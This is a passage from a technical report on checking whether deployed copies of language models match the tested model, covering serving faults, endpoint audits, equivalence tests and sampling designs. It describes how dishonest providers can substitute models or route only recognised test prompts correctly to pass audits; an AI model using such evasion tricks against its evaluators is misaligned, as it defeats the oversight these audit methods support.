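Some differences come from defective hardware. A chip can produce wrong results without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices. Each copy of a large model runs on several chips, so it is more likely to include a defective one. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and each copy uses eight, then 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, of copies include a defective chip. With 32 chips per copy, the share is about 3.2%.

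Most of those copies would probably pass an ordinary evaluation, because the faults appear only with certain data, voltages and temperatures, and some chips fail only after months of use. Meta therefore keeps testing chips after installation. One tool tests all its machines every 45 to 60 days during maintenance, and another gets through them all within days by running very short tests alongside normal work. Meta warns that corrupted calculations can change a language model's output and bypass privacy rules, but gives no figures for how often either happens.

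A temporary fault, such as a bit flipped by radiation, usually spoils one answer and so adds to within-unit variance, but a defective chip can keep spoiling answers from the same copy. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, deliberately flipped bits while six small models were running. Some flips had no effect, some crashed the program, and some changed the text without warning.

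### The Claude faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, faults in how Anthropic served Claude caused copies with the same model name to differ. The case is unusually well documented. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and aims for the same quality on all of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the faults that made the quality uneven.

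| Fault | Began | Anthropic's response | Models | Other cloud platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Fix from September 4, complete by September 18 | Sonnet 4 | At most 0.18% of requests on Amazon's, under 0.0004% on Google's |
| Out-of-place characters in answers | August 25 | Reversed the change on September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | None |
| The most probable token went missing | August 25 or 26 | Reversed the change from September 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | None |

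The routing error sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more traffic to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one request sent to the wrong servers.

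Routing was also "sticky", meaning the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. Suppose a conversation has 50 requests and 0.8% of all requests go wrong. If each request were routed independently, the conversation would have a 33% chance of at least one bad answer but would rarely have more than two. With perfectly sticky routing, 99.2% of conversations would have no bad answers and 0.8% would have 50. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing an evaluator who sends every question through one conversation tests only one server.

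The out-of-place characters came from a configuration error on Google's TPU chips. The error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, or obvious errors appeared in code.

The missing tokens were also caused by a fault on TPUs. Some steps of the calculation ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and the program sometimes dropped that token. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens could return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic switched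 to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it normally releases changes to a small "canary" group first, but none of this caught the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss the damage. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about, and the mix of symptoms on different platforms did not point to one cause.

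An average score could have revealed little. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions, 0.8% of them reach a faulty server, and half of those get a wrong answer as a result. The score falls by 0.4 points, but if it is near 80%, its standard error is 1.3 points. If 16% of the questions reached a faulty server, the score would fall by 8 points, which would be easy to see, but only for someone testing during that hour. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of the servers that handle real traffic.

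### Changes to the product around the model

In a later incident, users complained in March and April 2026 that Claude Code had become worse, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The weights and servers were not at fault, and the same models behaved normally through the API, the direct connection for programmers.

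On March 4, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it released a faulty update that erased the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that line, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

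Results from an API may therefore not hold for a product built on the same model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to identical questions sent to the APIs and chat websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with memory off. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the APIs. The largest gap, 28.4 points, was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user.

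The researchers then tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour through the APIs. Adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts barely changed the average absolute gap, which went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature made no significant difference to accuracy either. But they could not confirm that each website and API used the same weights, so part of the gap may come from different models.

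The gap between a model's API and web scores can go in either direction. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score a pseudo-scientific claim, with higher scores meaning stronger endorsement. GPT-4.1 averaged 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web in one round of tests, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web in another. An evaluator therefore cannot correct an API result by a standard amount and has to test the product itself.

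### Memory, long sessions and separate units

Copies that start out the same can also come to behave differently through use. The faulty Claude Code update of March 26 was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Two copies could have the same weights, software and system prompt, and only the one whose user had taken a long break would keep losing its earlier reasoning. Tests that used only short, fresh sessions could not have found this fault.

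Conversation history can change behaviour without any such bug. When earlier messages in a Kimi K2 conversation contained tool identifiers in an unfamiliar format, the model sometimes imitated them and produced invalid tool calls. Wang and colleagues review earlier research which found that memory and conversation context can make models less accurate or less stable. That research also found that personalised ChatGPT and Gemini sessions answered some prompts differently from API calls with no history.

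Evaluators therefore need a rule for when a copy has changed enough to count as a separate unit. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that a model name is too coarse to identify a hosted service, and define one by its model version, provider, protocol, text limit, price, speed, reliability and date. They work for a company that routes requests between providers, and they did not compare the quality of the answers. Their list includes price and speed, which rarely matter for a safety claim, but leaves out system prompts, tools and memory, which often do.

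A more useful rule is to treat a copy as a separate unit if it has a lasting feature that could change the claimed property by more than the equivalence margin. A defective chip, an ignored effort setting or a different set of tools can make a copy a separate unit, because each of these lasts. The current batch size is temporary, so its effect counts as within-unit variance. The text of a conversation is gone when the conversation ends, so an evaluator can treat it as part of the prompt and include long conversations in the test set. Stored memory carries over between tasks, so it counts as a feature of the copy.

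Suppose 1,000 copies of a coding agent save notes between tasks, and tests of fresh copies show that they ask before deleting files 99% of the time. If 20 users have told their agents never to ask, and those agents have saved the instruction, the result does not hold for those 20. The evaluator can run the same prompts on an agent with its memory and with its memory cleared. If the difference exceeds the margin, the agent needs to be tested separately or grouped with agents that have similar instructions. Because an agent that runs for months keeps adding to its notes, the evaluator should also state how much new memory an agent can add before the claim needs to be checked again.

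## Testing whether a copy matches the tested model

Comparing the files and settings of two copies takes minutes and is the easiest way to look for a lasting difference between them. If those match, a short set of diagnostic requests can reveal large faults in how a server runs the model, and a statistical comparison of many answers can reveal smaller ones.

### Files and settings

A matching hash shows that two copies have the same weight files, but not that their servers use those files the same way. Kimi K2 made too few valid tool calls on vLLM even though its weights were fine. According to vLLM, the main fix by the model's developer, Moonshot AI, was to a configuration file published with the weights, so a hash of the weights would have been the same before and after. Hashing every file in the model's repository, or recording the repository's exact version, is safer.

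Even that would miss steps that happen only inside a provider's service. For example, Moonshot's service rewrites the tool identifiers in earlier messages into a standard format before the model receives them. Running the published files does not include this step.

The settings in a request also need checking, because a server can accept a setting and then ignore it, as Azure's did with the reasoning effort for gpt-oss-120b. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked for endpoints that ignored temperature by sending 20 prompts at both temperature 0 and temperature 1 and comparing the first 16 tokens of the answers. Customers of a hosted model can run this kind of test too.

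### Short diagnostic suites

OpenAI publishes a script for checking servers that run its gpt-oss models. It sends requests that should lead to a tool call, then checks whether the model called the right tool and whether the reply is correctly formatted. According to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a correct server should produce no invalid requests and score above 90% on two measures: pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the share on which all k succeed. Pass^k is much harder to satisfy, since a server that gets each attempt right 90% of the time, independently, would succeed on all five of five attempts on only 59% of tasks. OpenAI describes the script as a smoke test that does not guarantee accuracy, and recommends running full benchmarks afterwards.

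Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a more thorough suite of six checks, with its Kimi K2.6 model in 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores for an earlier model. Many of these came from wrong sampling settings, but Moonshot then found widespread differences between its own service and those of other providers that were harder to explain.

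| Check | What the server has to do | Fault it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Enforce the required temperature and other settings | Wrong or ignored settings |
| OCRBench | Read text in images, in a five-minute test | Broken image handling |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Solve mathematics problems with very long answers | Cache faults, and quantisation damage that short tests miss |
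| K2VV ToolCall | Call tools at the right times and in a valid format | Tool errors, which add up over an agent's task |
| SWE-Bench | Complete whole programming tasks | Faults in long agentic work |

A server must pass the first check before the benchmarks begin. Running everything in sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Outsiders can't run the SWE-Bench check because Moonshot has not published it.

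Each check needs a pass mark, but a single mark can be misleading. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, documentation for a program that runs the tool-call check, gives a rough mark of 0.73 for how closely a server's decisions to call a tool match those of Moonshot's service. After repairs, the vLLM server scored 0.84 on a similar measure, but 24% of its calls were still invalid. The 0.73 mark is for a different Kimi model, so the comparison is loose, but it shows why the suite scores the format of calls separately from the decision to make them.

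A server that passes all six checks probably runs the model correctly. Passing is only indirect evidence that a refusal rate measured elsewhere still holds, because none of the checks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### Model Equality Testing

Diagnostic suites find the faults that their designers expected. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed a comparison that needs no list of faults and no correct answers. The evaluator sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a trusted reference, such as the published weights on the evaluator's own machine, and compares a sample of answers from each. To find out whether an endpoint has changed, the evaluator can use the endpoint's earlier answers as the reference.

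The next step is to measure how far apart the samples are. This requires a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two answers are. If x and x′ are two answers from the reference, and y and y′ are two from the endpoint, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y),

where E is the average over random draws. The first two terms measure how similar answers from the same source are, and the last measures how similar answers from different sources are. If the reference and the endpoint give every answer equally often, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

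Suppose the reference answers one prompt "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, while the endpoint's answers split 70/30. The simplest kernel is 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two endpoint answers with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and one of each with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The squared discrepancy is therefore

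0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

Two samples from the same model will differ somewhat by chance, so the last step is a permutation test. The evaluator pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two groups of the original sizes, recalculates the discrepancy, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the endpoint matches the reference, it doesn't matter which source an answer came from, so the real discrepancy should be typical of the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one.

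If ten answers from each source split 9–1 and 7–3, about 58% of random shuffles of the answers between the sources would produce a difference at least that large, so the evaluator would have no evidence that the sources differ. With 100 answers from each in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 would. Combining a few answers to each of many prompts can make a difference similarly easier to detect.

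Exact matching doesn't work for long answers, because two 50-token answers are rarely identical. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. This kernel needs far fewer answers than exact matching, but it can miss some differences completely. If one model answers "A A" or "B B" with equal probability, and another answers "A B" or "B A" with equal probability, each position has the same mix of tokens in both models, so the discrepancy is zero even though the two models never give the same answer.

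The test was simulated with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Its median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after one pass through the data, even though the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

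### Audits of commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as legitimate, so they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They flagged 11 endpoints. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Providers change their software often, so these results no longer reliably show which companies serve a model faithfully.

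An endpoint that the test flags as different may perform just as well. On programming problems, the discrepancy between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. After a flag, the evaluator still has to measure whether the claimed property has changed.

Shadow APIs resell access to proprietary models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, without documenting where the requests go. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. They audited eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. (Chang and colleagues used a similar idea to identify a model's pretraining run from 50 prompts.) At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers looked more like another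 model's than the advertised model's. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence, but not proof, that the services substituted other models.

Some endpoints that passed these tests still behaved very differently from the official model. At one service, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, and Model Equality Testing found no difference on mathematics or science questions. But its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 47 points below that of Google's own service, and the same statistical test found a difference on two sets of harmful requests. A pass therefore applies only to prompts like those in the test. Under one jailbreak attack, the model's harmfulness score was about 0.67 at all three services, compared with 0.90 for the official version, so a safety study that used these services would have understated the official model's risk.

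Zhang and colleagues also tried both methods on their own endpoints, some of which ran a substitute model. Model Equality Testing missed 18.67% of the substitutions, and LLMmap missed 5%. Benchmark scores can also fail to reveal a substitution. One service appeared to be running Qwen2.5 7B in place of GPT-4o mini. Qwen2.5 7B scores within 1.7 points of GPT-4o mini on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 11.1 points lower on the 2025 AIME.

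### Cheaper tests for constant monitoring

Model Equality Testing costs too much to run every hour on many endpoints. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which carry much more information than the text alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send an endpoint the single letter "x" and record the probabilities for the first token of its reply. Rounding makes these probabilities fluctuate, so the researchers average them over repeated requests and compare two periods with a permutation test. On small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

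A later method needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are nearly tied, because even a tiny change to the model can break such a tie. To find these prompts, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, sent short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that gave more than one answer. They then sent five of these prompts, three times each, to 53 endpoints every day for 23 days, and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the provider redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights.

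These tests show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. For example, one step of fine-tuning would probably change a refusal rate by much less than any reasonable margin. An evaluator can run these tests constantly and, when one detects a change, run a longer test of the claimed property.

Someone who has the published weights can check individual answers more closely. *DiFR* (2025) describes replaying an endpoint's answer on a trusted machine with the same sampling seed. Fixing the seed leaves the provider almost no choice about which tokens to return. In the paper's experiments, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly. The method requires the endpoint to use the shared seed or run at temperature 0.

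A dishonest provider might recognise test prompts and send only those to the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to make test prompts harder to recognise by using ordinary user prompts and asking for only one answer to each. The evaluator generates many answers to the same prompt from the published weights and ranks the provider's answer among them. If the models match, every rank is equally likely.

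### When "no difference found" is not enough

Suppose a reference model scores 80% on 500 questions and an endpoint scores 78% on 500 others of the same kind. The difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from the endpoint being 3 points better to 7 points worse. The difference is not significant on an ordinary significance test, but the endpoint could still be several points worse. With fewer questions, a real difference would be even easier to miss.

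Large tests have the opposite problem, because they can detect differences too small to matter. *When LLMs get significantly worse* reports a p-value below 0.00002 for an accuracy drop of 0.79%. In *NOLLI* (2026), a study of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language than the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well inside the study's 10-point margin.

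To show that two units are equivalent, the evaluator has to start from the hypothesis that they differ by at least an equivalence margin, m, and reject it. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests on the true difference between the units, d. One tests the hypothesis that d is −m or lower, and the other tests the hypothesis that d is m or higher. If the evaluator can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they can conclude that the difference is smaller than m in either direction. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −m and m.

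If both units have a true accuracy p, and every trial uses a fresh question, the number of trials needed on each side for 80% power is

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m².

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The 1.282 comes from allowing each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing, which leaves an 80% chance that both succeed. With 80% accuracy and a margin of 2 points, n is about 6,850. The 90% interval then extends about 1.1 points either side of the measured difference, so the endpoint passes if that difference is below 0.9 points. A margin of 1 point would need four times as many trials.

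The formula assumes the units are truly equal. If the endpoint is 1 point worse, which the margin allows, the evaluator needs about 19,800 trials per side for the same chance of showing that the difference is within the margin.

Fewer questions are needed if both units answer the same ones, because the number then depends on how often only one of them is right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found a median disagreement rate of 12%. Replacing 2p(1 − p) in the formula with 0.12 gives about 2,570 questions. Singh's table gives 1,855 because it uses 0.842 where the formula above has 1.282, which gives only 60% power when the true difference is zero.

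Two models with the same average accuracy can still get different questions right. This happened in 128 of the 145 comparisons where Singh found exactly equal accuracy. Published claims seldom establish even that the averages are equal. Singh also examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with a numerical limit, set in advance, on how far the scores could differ.

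### Faults that affect few requests

When the routing fault of August 2025 first appeared, it affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, and at its peak it affected 16%. Suppose that a fault of this kind lowers accuracy on the affected requests by 20 points, from 80% to 60%. At 0.8%, the average falls by 0.16 points. The number of trials per side needed to detect a fall of size δ with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, is

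n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.960 + 0.842)² / δ²,

or about 980,000. At 16%, the average falls by 3.2 points, and about 2,450 trials per side are enough. An equivalence test with a 2-point margin would very likely pass the endpoint at 0.8%. That would be correct, but only for a claim about the average.

Looking for a specific symptom takes far fewer requests. If a fifth of the affected answers contain something that healthy servers never produce, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question, then 0.16% of all answers contain it, and about 1,900 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the evaluator has to know what to look for and use many separate sessions, because routing can keep sending a session's requests to the same server.

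Mei and colleagues count unusual answers without specifying what kind of abnormality to look for. They use the advertised model's probabilities to calculate how surprising each answer is. Because an honest provider may use a different temperature, they adjust for any shift in the whole batch, then count the answers that are still far more surprising than expected. The method flags an endpoint if that count is higher than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

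The researchers tested this on mixtures in which a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, the new method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 set-ups. In the short-answer tests that allowed a comparison, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank test never detected the main substitutes. But the new method almost never detected one substitute, the previous release of the same model, when that model ran on the developer's own platform and wrote long answers.

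The method also passed endpoints that used 4-bit weights, at least on short answers. Mei and colleagues had counted some 4-bit versions as honest settings. That choice is reasonable for a customer checking whether a provider has swapped the model, but not for a claim about refusals, because some kinds of 4-bit compression reduce refusals by more than 50 points.

A fault can also be common but confined to one kind of prompt. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, storing a 7-billion-weight model at 4 bits lowered its accuracy on a test of social bias by 4.5 points overall, but by 9.1 points on questions that deliberately left out the information needed to single out a person. Reporting results separately for each kind of prompt makes such a fault easier to find, though each group has fewer prompts and so a wider margin of error.

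### False alarms from repeated tests

An evaluator who tests 50 unchanged endpoints every day at the 5% level should expect 2.5 false alarms a day, or about 900 a year. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues used it to combine results from three sets of prompts, testing each set at a third of 1%. With 31 endpoints each tested at 1% overall, they would expect at most about 0.3 false alarms, so chance cannot explain the 11 they flagged.

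Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction and never detects less. For K tests at level α, the evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. *NOLLI* applies this method to equivalence tests on 12 models.

Continuous monitoring has no fixed number of tests to correct for, so researchers usually set a very strict threshold or require a change to last. The study of token probabilities covered 189 endpoints for a combined 43 years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. Testing at the 5% level would have produced roughly 19,000 false alarms. The researchers required a shift to be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and large in absolute terms, which left 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted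 confirmed one, so the number of real changes is unknown. The study of near-tied prompts required each new pattern to last at least four days. This rule removes brief flukes, but it would also discard a real fault that an engineer fixed within a day.

A stricter threshold does not help if the comparison is unfair. When Mei and colleagues left penalties for repeated words out of their list of honest settings, their test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. The developer used such a penalty, so repeating the audit would have kept producing the same false alarm.

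Repeating an equivalence test raises the chance of a false pass. An endpoint whose true difference is exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. A provider that can retest until it passes will therefore often get a pass for an endpoint that should fail. The evaluator should fix the number of attempts in advance and report every result.

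## Choosing which units to test, and how many

A fleet may contain thousands of copies, and an evaluator can usually test only some of them. What the evaluator can infer about the untested copies depends on how they picked the tested ones and how they divided their effort between testing more copies and asking each one more questions.

### The list to draw from

To draw a random sample, an evaluator needs a list of every unit the claim covers. A developer can usually get one from the software that starts and stops its copies. The list soon goes out of date, so the developer should draw the sample and run the tests quickly, and treat any copy started after the list was made as not covered by the sample.

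Customers can list a provider's endpoints and regions but not the copies behind them, so they can sample copies only by sending requests. This samples copies in proportion to their traffic, which supports claims about the average request but not about the share of copies that are faulty. Routing may keep a session on the same copy, so each test request should open a new session.

Units drawn from production are better evidence than units supplied by the provider. A provider that knows 41 of its 100 copies are faulty can hand over the other 59, and the evaluator will find nothing wrong. Even an honest provider might send a freshly installed copy with no stored memory, or the checkpoint that scored best in its own tests.

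Manufacturers who buy parts in bulk face the same problem. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, Harold Dodge reasoned that inspectors should pick their sample at random from the whole lot. For an AI fleet, the provider could commit to a list of its copies before the evaluator picks from it at random. An evaluator who can't choose from such a list can test through ordinary customer accounts. If they have to accept a copy the provider supplies, they can at least compare its answers with those of the public endpoint, using the methods in the previous section.

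### Random, stratified, clustered and worst-case samples

In a simple random sample, every unit has the same chance of selection, so the evaluator doesn't need to know what makes units differ. But a small sample can miss a rare type. If 5% of copies run on one kind of chip, a random sample of 12 copies will include none of them 54% of the time.

In stratified sampling, the evaluator sorts the units into strata, groups that share a feature such as hardware, provider or version, and draws a random sample from each. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains that this gives a more precise estimate when units vary little within strata compared with between them. Suppose the units' true failure rates have a variance of 9 squared percentage points, 8 of which come from differences between types of chip. With 12 units chosen at random from the whole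 fleet, the standard error of the average failure rate is √(9/12), or 0.87 points. If each type of chip appears in the sample in proportion to its share of the fleet, the standard error falls to √(1/12), or 0.29 points.

In clustered sampling, the evaluator picks a few groups, such as data centres, and tests many units in each. This saves effort, but units in the same data centre often share software and faults, so each extra one adds less information. The design effect,

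D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for this. Here b is the number of units tested in each cluster, and ρ is the share of the variance between units that comes from differences between clusters. In one of Stevenson's examples, an aid project wants to know how many households still use the cooking stoves it gave them. With 75 households in each village and a ρ of 0.2, D is 15.8, so the survey has to cover about 7,200 households in 96 villages. About 450 households chosen independently would give the same precision. With the same ρ, 100 copies from five data centres are worth only about 21 independent copies.

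Prompts also come in related groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for these groups can more than triple the standard error on popular AI benchmarks.

To check a claim that no unit exceeds some limit, testing the units most likely to fail, such as those with the lowest precision or the oldest serving software, can be more efficient than testing a random sample. Epidemiologists call this risk-based sampling. Suppose 5% of a large fleet is defective, and half of the defective copies belong to a high-risk group that makes up a tenth of the fleet. A quarter of that group is then defective, so testing 11 of its copies gives a 96% chance of finding at least one defect. A random sample of the whole fleet would need 59 copies for a 95% chance.

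Testing only the copies thought to be high-risk reduces the number of tests needed only if those copies do fail more often. If they are no worse than the others, testing 11 of them gives only a 43% chance of finding a faulty one. Guesses about which copies are high-risk can easily be wrong, since even 4-bit formats differ widely in how much they reduce refusals. A sample of the worst copies will also overstate the fleet's average failure rate.

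### More units or more questions

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate a large fleet's average failure rate from k randomly chosen units, with m separate trials on each. Let σ_u be the standard deviation of the units' true rates, and σ_w the standard deviation of a single trial within one unit. The standard error of the estimate is

√(σ_u²/k + σ_w²/(km)).

The second term shrinks with the total number of trials, but the first shrinks only with the number of units. The table shows three ways to allocate 10,000 trials when σ_u is 3 points and σ_w is 30 points, the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail trial with a 10% failure rate.

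| Units | Trials on each | Error from the choice of units | Error from the trials | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The 150 small models trained by Chang and colleagues show the same effect in real data. The models' average non-refusal rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between pretraining runs of one recipe and 2.1 points between post-training seeds within a run. The researchers estimate that one run with four post-training seeds gives a recipe's average with a standard error of 2.93 points, while two runs with one seed each give 2.43. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 12 runs with one seed each, and is impossible with fewer than eight runs, however many post-training seeds each has.

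Testing models from more runs also gives an average response profile that better represents the recipe. Chang and colleagues estimated how reliably the average profile of a few models does this, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One model scores 0.76, and three models from separate runs score 0.90. Adding a second post-training seed for each run raises the score only to 0.92.

Comparing two methods takes even more units. After finding large differences between seeds in their Greek fine-tuning experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 training runs per method, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

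### When all units answer the same prompts

The formula assumes that every trial uses its own prompt. In practice, evaluators usually give all units the same list, and an unusually hard list then raises every unit's failure rate together. If σ_q² is the part of σ_w² that comes from differences between prompts, and σ_e² is the rest, the standard error becomes

√(σ_u²/k + σ_q²/m + σ_e²/(km)).

The middle term does not contain k, so testing more units does not reduce it. If prompts account for half of σ_w² in the example above, the standard errors for one, ten and 100 units become 3.0, 1.2 and 2.2 points. Testing 100 units on the same 100 prompts is now less precise than testing ten units on the same 1,000 prompts.

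Asking a model the same questions again averages out the noise in its answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. Wang (2025) separates these two kinds of noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

Shared prompts are still an advantage when the aim is to compare units. In Wang's HumanEval example, two models' scores have to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different at the 5% level if the scores are treated as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem, and averaging several answers to each problem, lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. A sensible compromise is to give all units a common set of prompts for comparison, and each unit an additional set of its own for estimating the fleet's average.

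The scoring method is another shared source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed 141 answers to safety prompts, each labelled by three AI judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. If one judge labels every unit's answers, its bias affects the fleet's average no matter how many units the evaluator tests. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings of the prompt would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much would have cut it by only about 5% more.

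### The best number of trials per unit

Testing another unit often has a fixed cost, such as loading the weights onto a machine. Let c_u be that cost and c_t the cost of one trial, so that k units with m trials each cost k(c_u + m·c_t). With a total budget C, the evaluator can afford k = C / (c_u + m·c_t) units. Substituting this into the error formula for separate prompts gives a squared error of

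(σ_u² + σ_w²/m)(c_u + m·c_t) / C.

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on m. One, m·c_t·σ_u², grows with m, and the other, c_u·σ_w²/m, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

m = √((c_u/c_t) × (σ_w²/σ_u²)).

If adding a unit uses as much of the budget as 400 trials, and σ_w is ten times σ_u as before, the best number of trials per unit, m, is √(400 × 100), or 200. A budget equivalent to 12,000 trials then covers 20 units and gives a standard error of 0.82 points. The choice of m matters little, since either 100 or 400 trials per unit would give 0.87 points, but using the whole budget on one unit would give 3.0 points.

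The best number of trials per unit, m, does not depend on the budget, so an evaluator with more money should test more units, not run more trials on each. If a new unit costs almost nothing, one trial per unit is best. For example, a customer who may reach another copy by opening a new session should run one trial per session.

The same formula shows how to divide effort between pretraining and post-training. With Chang and colleagues' compute figures (745 processor-hours for a pretraining run and 30 for safety training) and their estimates of the variation at each stage, it gives 3.9, or about four post-training seeds per pretraining run. Reaching a standard error of 1 point would then take nine pretraining runs and about 7,800 processor-hours, compared with 12 runs and 9,300 hours using one seed per run.

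An evaluator rarely knows σ_u before testing. Messing recommends running a small pilot study that varies everything likely to vary in use, then designing the main study around the largest sources of error. For a fleet, the pilot has to include several units.

### Showing that few units are defective

Other claims are about the share of units that are defective. A unit might count as defective, for example, if it helps with more than 5% of risky requests. If a share p of a large fleet is defective, the chance that none of n randomly chosen units is defective is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and n at 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%. So if 59 random units all pass a test that never misses a defect, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that less than 5% of the fleet is defective.

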